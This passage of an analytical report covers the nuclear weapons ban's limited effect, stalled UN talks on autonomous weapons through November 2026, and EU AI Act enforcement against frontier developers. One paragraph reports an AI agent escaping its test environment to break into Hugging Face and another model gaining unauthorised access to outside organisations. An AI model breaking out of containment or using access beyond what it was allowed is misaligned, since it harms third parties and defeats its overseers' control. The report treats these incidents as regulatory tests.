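All nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025, and most deployed new weapon systems, as SIPRI reports in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, who compile SIPRI's estimates, give the totals in *World nuclear forces* (2026).

| Warheads, January 2026 | Estimate | Change in a year |
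|---|---|---|
| In military stockpiles, for potential use | 9,745 | Up about 130 |
| Of these, deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 | Up about 100 |
| All warheads, including retired ones | 12,187 | Down |

The world had about 14,900 nuclear warheads at the start of 2017, the year the ban was written, and has about 2,700 fewer now. The ban had nothing to do with this decline. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired, and Kristensen and Korda expect new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. The increases in the table are less certain than they look because they partly reflect a new assessment of Russian forces.

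Individual governments' decisions are clearer evidence. In March 2021, two months after the ban took effect, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. China added about 20 warheads in 2025 and now has about 620. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said France would no longer publish the arsenal's size. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired the month before.

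Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the treaty aims to reduce a risk that cannot be measured by counting casualties, as Landmine Monitor does for mines. Warhead numbers are only a rough substitute, because a smaller arsenal on high alert could be more dangerous than a larger one in storage. Still, it is hard to find any measure on which the nuclear-armed states have moved towards the ban. The treaty's members obey it, but almost none of them had nuclear weapons to give up. They have destroyed no warheads under it, whereas the landmine treaty's members destroyed millions of mines.

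### The supporters' reply

Supporters want the treaty to make nuclear weapons shameful over decades, as chemical weapons became, and so harder to finance, host and justify. They do not claim that it has disarmed anyone. *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) discussed this aim a year after the vote. The treaty has been in force for five years, which is a short time in which to judge whether it is achieving that aim.

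The opponents' behaviour gives the supporters some encouragement. If the ban were meaningless, the United States would not have needed to lobby its allies against it in 2016. In 2018 all five great powers jointly declared that the ban did not bind them and did not contribute to customary law. An early objection can exempt a state from a new customary rule, so their lawyers evidently saw a legal reason to record theirs. In October 2020, as the fiftieth ratification approached, the United States wrote to governments that had joined, telling them they had made "a strategic error" and urging them to withdraw.

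The ban may also have influenced how states talk about nuclear threats. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit", a few months after Russia had made several over Ukraine. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". ICAN sees the ban's influence in that wording. It may be right, but China and India had their own reasons to want Russia to stop making threats. Russia continued to hint at nuclear use after the G20 statement, and in November 2024 it widened the circumstances in which its doctrine allows nuclear use.

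World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* makes the optimistic case but acknowledges Russia's nuclear threats. It also notes that Nina Tannenwald, a leading scholar of the taboo on using nuclear weapons, has asked whether that taboo is vanishing. The ban gives other states clearer grounds for condemning a threat, but so far it has not made threats rarer.

### Has money moved?

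A stigma against nuclear weapons should be relatively easy to see in finance, because a pension fund can sell shares without asking any government. In January 2018, six months after the vote, ABP, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund and one of the largest in Europe, said it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons. It cited changes in society, including at the international level. The decision looks like an effect of the treaty, or at least of the campaign behind it. Norway's government fund is weaker evidence, because it began excluding such companies more than ten years before the treaty existed.

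The Dutch peace group PAX and ICAN regularly count the banks, funds and insurers with substantial investments in these companies. They counted 287 in their early 2024 report and 260 in the next, a year later. But the value of the shares and bonds these investors held rose over the same period, from about $477 billion to $514 billion.

Nuclear weapons companies probably would not have run short of capital even if many more investors had left. Textron stopped making cluster bombs when it was losing government buyers, but companies that build missiles and submarines for nuclear forces have long contracts with governments that consider the work essential. Divestment can embarrass such a company and might slightly raise its borrowing costs, but its main customer can pay it more to cover them.

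### Two experiments on public opinion

ICAN's strategy also depends on the public turning against governments that keep nuclear weapons or rely on them. Three political scientists tested how firm public support for the ban is, starting in the United States with *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022). They surveyed about 1,200 Americans and randomly divided them into five groups. One group was asked only whether the country should join the ban. The other four each read one argument against joining before answering.

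About 65 per cent of the first group were in favour. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, re-ran the analysis, found no serious errors and reported these effects:

| What people read first | Change in support for joining, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The ban is weakly enforced and verified | −19.1 |
| America needs its weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 |
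| People like you oppose the ban | −10.4 |
| The ban undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 |

The first two effects are large, but the last is uncertain, at just under twice its standard error of 4.4 points. A single message about weak verification reduced support for joining from a clear majority to about 46 per cent. This makes verification, the treaty's weakest provision, also the easiest one for an American government to use against it. None of the messages made people like nuclear weapons any better, so Americans' dislike of the weapons seems fairly stable, and much more stable than their opinion of this treaty.

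*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports a parallel experiment that the same researchers had run in Japan with 1,333 people. In the group that read no argument, 75 per cent wanted Japan to join the treaty, 17.7 per cent were opposed and the rest were undecided. Support stayed between 72 and 75 per cent whichever argument people read. With about 265 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a shift of a few points, but not one as large as the biggest American shifts. The survey ran from 9 to 12 August 2019, beginning on the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, which may have raised support a little but is unlikely to explain a majority of more than four to one.

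Baron and colleagues concluded that Japanese leaders could not "hide from the Treaty" and suggested that a future government might at least send observers to the treaty's meetings. Six years later, Japan has not sent any. News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer* reports that it declined again in November 2026, when Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi said that progress required the involvement of nuclear-armed states. Asagiri adds that the government is considering an emergency exception to its rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country.

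These results are bad for the strategy in both countries. The American government could probably talk its public out of supporting the ban, and the Japanese government could ignore its public without having to persuade it. Neither experiment measures what decades of campaigning might do, since each recorded answers just after people had read one short text. But the stigma should be strongest in Japan, and even there it has not changed policy.

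### Why the landmine method did less here

The landmine campaign could quote retired generals who said that armies did not need mines. Some retired officers have said the same of nuclear weapons, including Lee Butler, who had commanded America's strategic nuclear forces, but no nuclear-armed government has accepted the argument. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s, more leaders have come to see nuclear weapons as protection. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that some now advocate them as "a guarantee against attack by a hostile state". A campaign has to persuade the people who believe this, whether or not they are right.

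Cheating also matters far more with nuclear weapons than with landmines. A country that had destroyed its mines would be slightly worse off if a neighbour secretly kept ten thousand, but a rival that secretly kept ten nuclear warheads could threaten to destroy the country's cities. A government can therefore give up mines without being sure that everyone else has, but it would need to be nearly certain before giving up its last warheads, and the ban treaty does not yet have an inspection system.

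The treaty also requires more of allies than the earlier bans did. Canada and most European states could renounce mines and cluster munitions and remain in NATO, and Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty let them fight beside Americans who still used the weapon. The nuclear ban has no such clause, and it is hard to see how one would have worked, because NATO's strategy depends on nuclear deterrence and several members host American nuclear bombs. In the week of the 2017 vote, Germany disclosed that it had looked into whether it could legally help pay for French and British nuclear weapons (Gibbons 2017, *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*). German interest has grown since, and in March 2026 Macron said that France was already discussing nuclear cooperation with Germany and Britain.

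Allies of nuclear-armed states have grown warier of even observing the ban treaty's meetings. According to the Arms Control Association, Germany, Norway and Belgium observed the first two but not the third, in March 2025, which 55 members and 31 observer states attended. Australia's Labor Party resolved in 2018 to sign the treaty once in government, on conditions that included effective verification. Labor has governed since May 2022, but Australia has not signed.

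Nuclear campaigners also had less leverage than landmine campaigners over governments that refused to join. Landmines injured new people every week, so there was always fresh evidence of the harm. The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are powerful witnesses, but fewer are alive each year, and campaigners have to argue mostly from what might happen. Activists can lobby members of parliament in London and Paris but can do little in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang, so the British and French governments can answer that the campaign would disarm democracies first.

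The nuclear ban is in force and has 75 parties out of some 195 states, so it has passed both of Finnemore and Sikkink's marks for critical mass. Yet no norm cascade has followed among the nuclear-armed states or their allies. The treaty lacks the support of any critical state, in this case the nine with nuclear weapons, and membership alone cannot make up for that.

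## 2013 to 2026: Autonomous weapons and the limits of consensus

The supporters of the nuclear ban wrote their treaty without any nuclear-armed state. On autonomous weapons, many of the same governments, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, have instead spent thirteen years working through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus. The landmine and cluster munitions campaigns both left that forum, but these governments have stayed because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it. In November 2026 its members agreed to continue drafting until 2028, without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

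### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. The *Rolling text* (2025) is a working document of the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, whose chair revised it between sessions. Its draft definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The same model of attack drone could meet this definition or not, depending on how an army uses it.

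| How the drone works | Who picks the target | Autonomous under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator watches the video and steers it into a truck | The operator | No |
| The operator marks a truck, and software steers the last 500 metres in case the enemy jams the signal | The operator | Probably not |
| It patrols ten square kilometres and hits any vehicle that its software identifies as military | The software | Yes |

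Any rule on autonomy is hard to verify. An inspector can open a cluster shell and count what is inside, but these three drones could look identical inside and out because only their software and orders differ.

Warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, and few governments want to ban them. Most states that want a treaty therefore back a proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In the version that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) put forward in 2021, the ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict and weapons designed to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits on what they may attack, where and for how long, and a person would have to be able to step in and switch them off.

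The ship's gun would be legal, since it fires at missiles for short periods while the crew watches. The patrolling drone might be legal for an hour over empty desert, but not for a week over a town. If its software targeted soldiers instead of vehicles, the drone would be illegal anywhere.

Supporters disagree about what the ban should cover. Some would include only weapons that cannot be used in line with the existing laws of war. Armies are already forbidden to use those, so such a ban would add little except clarity. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would add much more, which is why armies resist it. A narrow definition can also make a ban meaningless. In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, which hardly any army would want.

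### Talking in Geneva, 2013 to 2023

The campaign against autonomous weapons began in 2013, when a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, urged governments to halt work on them, NGOs launched the Stop Killer Robots coalition, and Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban. That November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts to discuss them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 it produced eleven non-binding principles, which affirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

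Many states asked for treaty negotiations at the convention's 2021 review conference. Russia, India and the United States were among those that refused, and the talks continued as before. Truthout's *Biden Administration Rejects Calls for Ban on Killer Robots* reports that just before the conference an American official, Josh Dorosin, said Washington preferred a "non-binding code of conduct".

In 2023 the members gave the expert group a three-year mandate to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). The mandate left open what kind of instrument this would be, so nobody had to say whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group from 2024, described the task to delegates as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations, 2026).

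### Austria takes the subject to New York

Austria responded by building support elsewhere while staying in the Geneva talks. In October 2022 it read a joint statement by 70 states at the UN General Assembly. Costa Rica held a conference for Latin America and the Caribbean in February 2023, where more than thirty governments called for a binding treaty. Caribbean states issued their own declaration that September. The Philippines hosted an Indo-Pacific meeting in Manila in December, and Sierra Leone hosted West African governments in April 2024.

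These conferences included states that had little say in Geneva. More than sixty UN members, many of them small and poor, do not belong to the CCW, and some CCW members cannot afford to send experts to every session. The series ended in Vienna in late April 2024, with 144 states attending. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat in charge, had also worked on the 2014 conference that led to the nuclear pledge, and both efforts used much the same method.

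Austria also led a yearly resolution in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

| Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The next one set up two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to every UN member. In den Bosch told the meeting that his group had started with "a concern of the future" and was now dealing with "a topic of today", according to the Government of the Netherlands.

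These majorities are large partly because the resolutions required so little. The 2025 text, which got 156 votes in committee, urged the CCW's members to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports. A government could vote for that and still oppose a treaty, or oppose negotiating one anywhere but Geneva. The Biden administration, for example, voted for two of the resolutions while rejecting a treaty. The United States switched to opposing the resolution in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, but this was a smaller change than it looks because Washington had opposed binding rules all along.

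### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea instead sought weaker commitments on a wider range of military AI. Their summits cover autonomous weapons as well as software that helps commanders choose targets or plan operations, and they produce political declarations that states don't have to ratify.

The first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, produced a call for responsible use that about sixty governments endorsed, including the United States and China. The organisers had not invited Russia. The United States used the summit to launch its own declaration, which Breaking Defense (2023) describes as a set of non-binding "best practices [and] principles" based on Pentagon policy. More than fifty states eventually endorsed that declaration.

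The next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint", which says that humans should stay involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. Around sixty states endorsed it, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed twenty principles on matters such as testing, training and clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want limits but fear falling behind rivals that accept none.

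A voluntary text is meant to attract states that would never sign a treaty, but here the two leading makers of AI dropped out one after the other, though signing would have committed them to very little. The summits have still been of some use, because defence ministries now compare how they test and approve these systems. But if the United States will not endorse even optional principles, supporters of a treaty have much less reason to settle for something softer to keep Washington on board.

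### The September text

By 2025 the expert group's rolling text had a structure that many states could accept. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed its mix of prohibitions and regulations and urged delegates to adopt or strengthen it. The text's main safeguard was "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate from the text. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), still only about half of its members.

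The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as in den Bosch later told the conference's preparatory committee (United Nations, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it an important step (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*). For the first time all 128 members had agreed on a description of the weapons they were discussing.

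Agreement required large concessions. American and Russian negotiators had removed provisions on ethics and oversight from the draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation. Some mentions of human judgement and control remained, but a United Nations transcript shows that Turkey said they created no new legal standard and that the group's work should not become "a step towards" a binding instrument. States that had already explained why the text committed them to nothing agreed to send it to the review conference.

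### Six days in November

On 12 and 13 November, before the conference began, two routine CCW meetings, on mines and on unexploded munitions, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted any member to be able to stop them. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the Russian demand "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected. Magnus Løvold, whose reports are the most detailed account of the week, works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

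On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that evening. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, got round this by letting delegates talk informally in closed meetings without observers. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

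On Tuesday and Wednesday, states considered two more ambitious proposals. One was to negotiate a binding protocol, a new treaty attached to the CCW, by 2028. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted it done within one year. About a dozen states backed the one-year deadline, while a clear majority backed 2028. Pakistan told delegates that the decision would make or break the convention's credibility.

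Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published its tally under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news site, describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The difference would matter in a vote, but it mattered less in Geneva, where decisions required consensus and even 127 supporters would not have been enough.

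By Thursday evening, the main parts of the 2028 proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text that someone has not accepted. Delegates had also added a sentence saying the protocol would mostly clarify existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary".

The talks were due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday. Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments, and Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni as the deadline approached, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands."

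On Saturday 21 November, the supporters made one concession after another through the night. The table follows the account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or else "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or else an "instrument or instruments" |
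| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", which nobody could define |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate "by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

By two in the morning the proposal was no longer a mandate for a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both terms were gone by half past three, and the negotiators announced a deal an hour later.

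The expert group will now meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. In a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

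Members are now supposed to write an instrument, a small advance on the 2023 mandate, under which they were writing only elements of one. The Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

### What the United States objected to

Accounts of the week describe different roles for Russia and the United States, although headlines blamed them together. The United States opposed a binding mandate from the start and asked for five years of talks about guidelines. According to Løvold, Russia raised the objections that held up the deal after midnight on Saturday, including the one to "negotiate", and its head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States then joined the consensus on a mandate that lasts two years instead of five and leaves a binding protocol possible.

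Because Russia rejected "negotiate", American delegates never had to say whether they would accept it, so we cannot conclude that they would have. Russia's refusal may have spared other governments from taking a position too. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a partly binding document, and Germany preferred the term "international instrument". Several of these governments had signed the principles in A Coruña nine months earlier.

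The American case against a treaty has been fairly consistent. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, argues that autonomy can help armies obey the laws of war. For instance, a missile that can recognise an ambulance and turn away is better than one that cannot. In 2023 officials added that a treaty would hold back the countries that complied with it. At the March 2026 session American delegates again rejected fixed thresholds for human control, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy.

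This argument has some merit, since a rule requiring human approval for every shot would ban the ship's gun, which has to react faster than its crew can. But the two-part proposal would permit that gun, and probably the careful missile too. The argument applies to a badly written treaty, which the United States could have used the negotiations to prevent. The concern that countries would cheat is harder to answer because inspectors could see so little.

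### What one objection can do

Consensus in the CCW means no member formally objects. The rule covers the agenda and speaking order as well as the treaty text, and members never vote to settle a dispute. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". The *CCW Report* from the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will describes how states had prevented debate at earlier meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking observers.

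The consensus rule also favors states that want to keep things as they are, because they lose nothing if a meeting fails and can simply wait. States that want change need an agreement, so as the deadline approaches they start making concessions without getting any in return. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

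But each of them also had a veto. Norway, Austria and Mexico had helped block a weak agreement on cluster munitions in the same forum in 2011. If Austria or Ireland had rejected the word "elaborate", the expert group would have had no new mandate. Supporters would then have had a clear failure like those that led Canada and Norway to start their own processes. By accepting it, they kept the talks going and gave every hesitant government a reason to wait until 2028.

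### Stay, go to the General Assembly, or start again

The case for staying in the CCW is stronger than campaigners admit. In 1995 its members agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Sweden and the Red Cross had pushed for the ban, armies had not yet used such lasers in war, and all five great powers later joined. American mine policy is still close to the convention's 1996 rules on mines, even though the United States rejects the full ban. A weak rule may protect more people than a strong one if the largest armies would accept only the weak one. Military powers that take part in the talks can also explain how the weapons work, and they find it harder to dismiss definitions they helped to write.

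But many armies want autonomous drones, whereas few wanted blinding lasers. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. The only new weapons law the CCW's members have adopted in thirty years is a 2003 protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions.

Supporters could instead ask the General Assembly for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as supporters of the nuclear ban did. Every UN member could take part, including states outside the CCW, and the treaty could cover police and border forces, which the CCW's rules on armed conflict mostly do not. Russia and the United States could participate but could not block the agenda if the sponsors refused a consensus rule at the start, which the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did not do. The sponsors would also have to find out how many of the 164 states that voted for the 2025 resolution would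 vote for a conference if Washington lobbied against it.

A stand-alone process would give supporters the most control. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and others to prepare one modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. In a year or two, before armies build their plans around the weapons, willing states could write the ban on targeting people that the Geneva talks will probably never produce. It might also matter less whether the great powers join than it did for nuclear weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build autonomous weapons. If that is right, a hundred states that outlawed private production and controlled exports of key parts would do some good even if Russia and the United States stayed out.

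Such a treaty would do much less to restrain armies at war. The landmine campaign could argue that commanders hardly needed mines, but commanders in Ukraine clearly need drones. The five states that left the landmine ban because they feared Russia are also unlikely to join a new treaty that limits their drones.

The November decision does not prevent supporters from drafting a treaty elsewhere while the expert group meets, and that prospect might make the treaty's opponents in Geneva more flexible. A General Assembly conference that decides by majority looks like the best of the three options, because it avoids the veto and excludes no one. Its value would depend on the countries that make these weapons and might still be persuaded, such as Germany, France, Britain, South Korea and Turkey. In November, none of them was asking for a fully binding treaty.

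## 2021 to 2026: AI rules that smaller powers wrote for their own markets

In Geneva, one government could stop more than a hundred others from adopting an agenda, but a government needs no one else's consent to regulate what companies sell inside its own borders. The European Union has used this freedom more than anyone through its AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021. The Act excludes military AI, including autonomous weapons, but it puts duties on the companies that build the most capable civilian models. Nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. If they come to follow the European rules everywhere, a middle power will have set a norm for an industry based mostly elsewhere, without negotiating with the United States or China.

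### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this outcome the Brussels effect, after the city where the EU makes its laws. For example, EU law required new phones to have a USB-C socket from the end of 2024. Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C in September 2023. It sold them worldwide, including in the United States, where no law required the change, because a separate European version would have cost more than it was worth.

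Bradford sets five conditions for the effect, and frontier AI meets some of them better than others.

| Bradford's condition | Frontier AI in the EU |
|---|---|
| The market is too large to give up | Mostly met: about 450 million fairly wealthy people |
| The regulator has the skill and power to enforce its rules | Partly met: strong legal powers, but a small staff |
| It chooses stricter rules than other governments | Met for general-purpose models |
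| The rules cover something that cannot move away to escape them | Met: European customers stay in Europe wherever the company is |
| Companies cannot cheaply treat that market separately | Disputed |

Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute over the last condition. Christoph (2026) argues that the EU's privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full paperwork. Iradukunda (2025) disagrees, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

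Each is right about a different kind of duty. A developer can easily write a risk report for just one regulator. But if it tests whether a model could help someone make biological weapons and fixes the problems it finds, or protects the model better against theft, everyone who uses that model benefits. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for testing and security, and weakest for disclosure.

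### What the Act requires of model developers

The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models, and the Act became law in 2024. Developers of these models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception.

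The developer of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act requires those reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the Act's rules. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, which was published on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days, if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, to fifteen days for some other serious harms. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but those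 that don't sign it must prove compliance another way.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral, but no Chinese developer. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act.

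According to Schwab and colleagues, the code has two weaknesses: it does not strictly require outside testers, and its details bind only the companies that sign it. The Commission had the power to extend a code to every developer until the EU removed that power in 2026.

### Delay for some rules, enforcement for others

That change was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. Its main purpose was to give companies more time. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

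The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers over them, as the law firm Cooley points out. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role by making it the only supervisor of products that a developer builds on its own model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. The EU therefore gave more time mostly to companies that sell or use AI for particular tasks, many of them European, and kept the original timetable for frontier developers.

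The EU AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties took effect. The office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, impose fines, and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than thirty companies received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Mätzler also says the Office had been very cooperative before the requests.

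Two incidents that summer gave the Office an early test. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both incidents happened even though the companies had signed the code. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered, among other things, whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of.

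On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Lawyers told reporters that it exempts research, including testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a large gap, because an agent that breaks out of a test can do harm before it goes on the market.

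The Office may also have too few staff to pursue such cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. So far, the Office's enforcement has consisted of questions and warnings.

### What a fine is worth against a market

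The largest possible fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a turnover of about $350 billion in 2024, so its largest possible fine would be more than $10 billion. A company's decision to obey, pay the fine or leave Europe depends on how much it earns there, and few AI developers publish that figure. The table compares two invented developers of the same size. Each spends 60 cents of every euro it earns on serving customers, mostly on computing.

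| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €40 billion | €40 billion |
| Share earned in the EU | 20% | 5% |
| EU revenue, lost each year if it leaves | €8 billion | €2 billion |
| What remains of that after serving customers (40%) | €3.2 billion | €0.8 billion |
| Largest possible fine (3% of worldwide turnover) | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

Developer A would lose more in one year by leaving than by paying the largest fine. Developer B would lose less by leaving, and might leave if it expected to pay such a fine every year. At these costs, one year's loss from leaving equals the largest fine when a developer earns 7.5 per cent of its revenue in the EU, because 40 per cent of 7.5 is 3.

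The fine cannot drive developer A out of Europe, and it may not make A comply. If following the rules costs A more than €1.2 billion a year, A could save money by breaking them and paying the fine. The power Regnier mentioned, to order the model withdrawn, is a stronger threat because A would lose the whole €3.2 billion a year. But the Commission is less likely to use that power because withdrawal would also cut off European customers who had come to rely on the model.

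Any fine on Alphabet or Meta would depend on the company's total income, most of which comes from advertising. A single AI model may earn either company little in Europe, so keeping that model out of the EU could be the cheaper option.

### Have American and Chinese developers changed?

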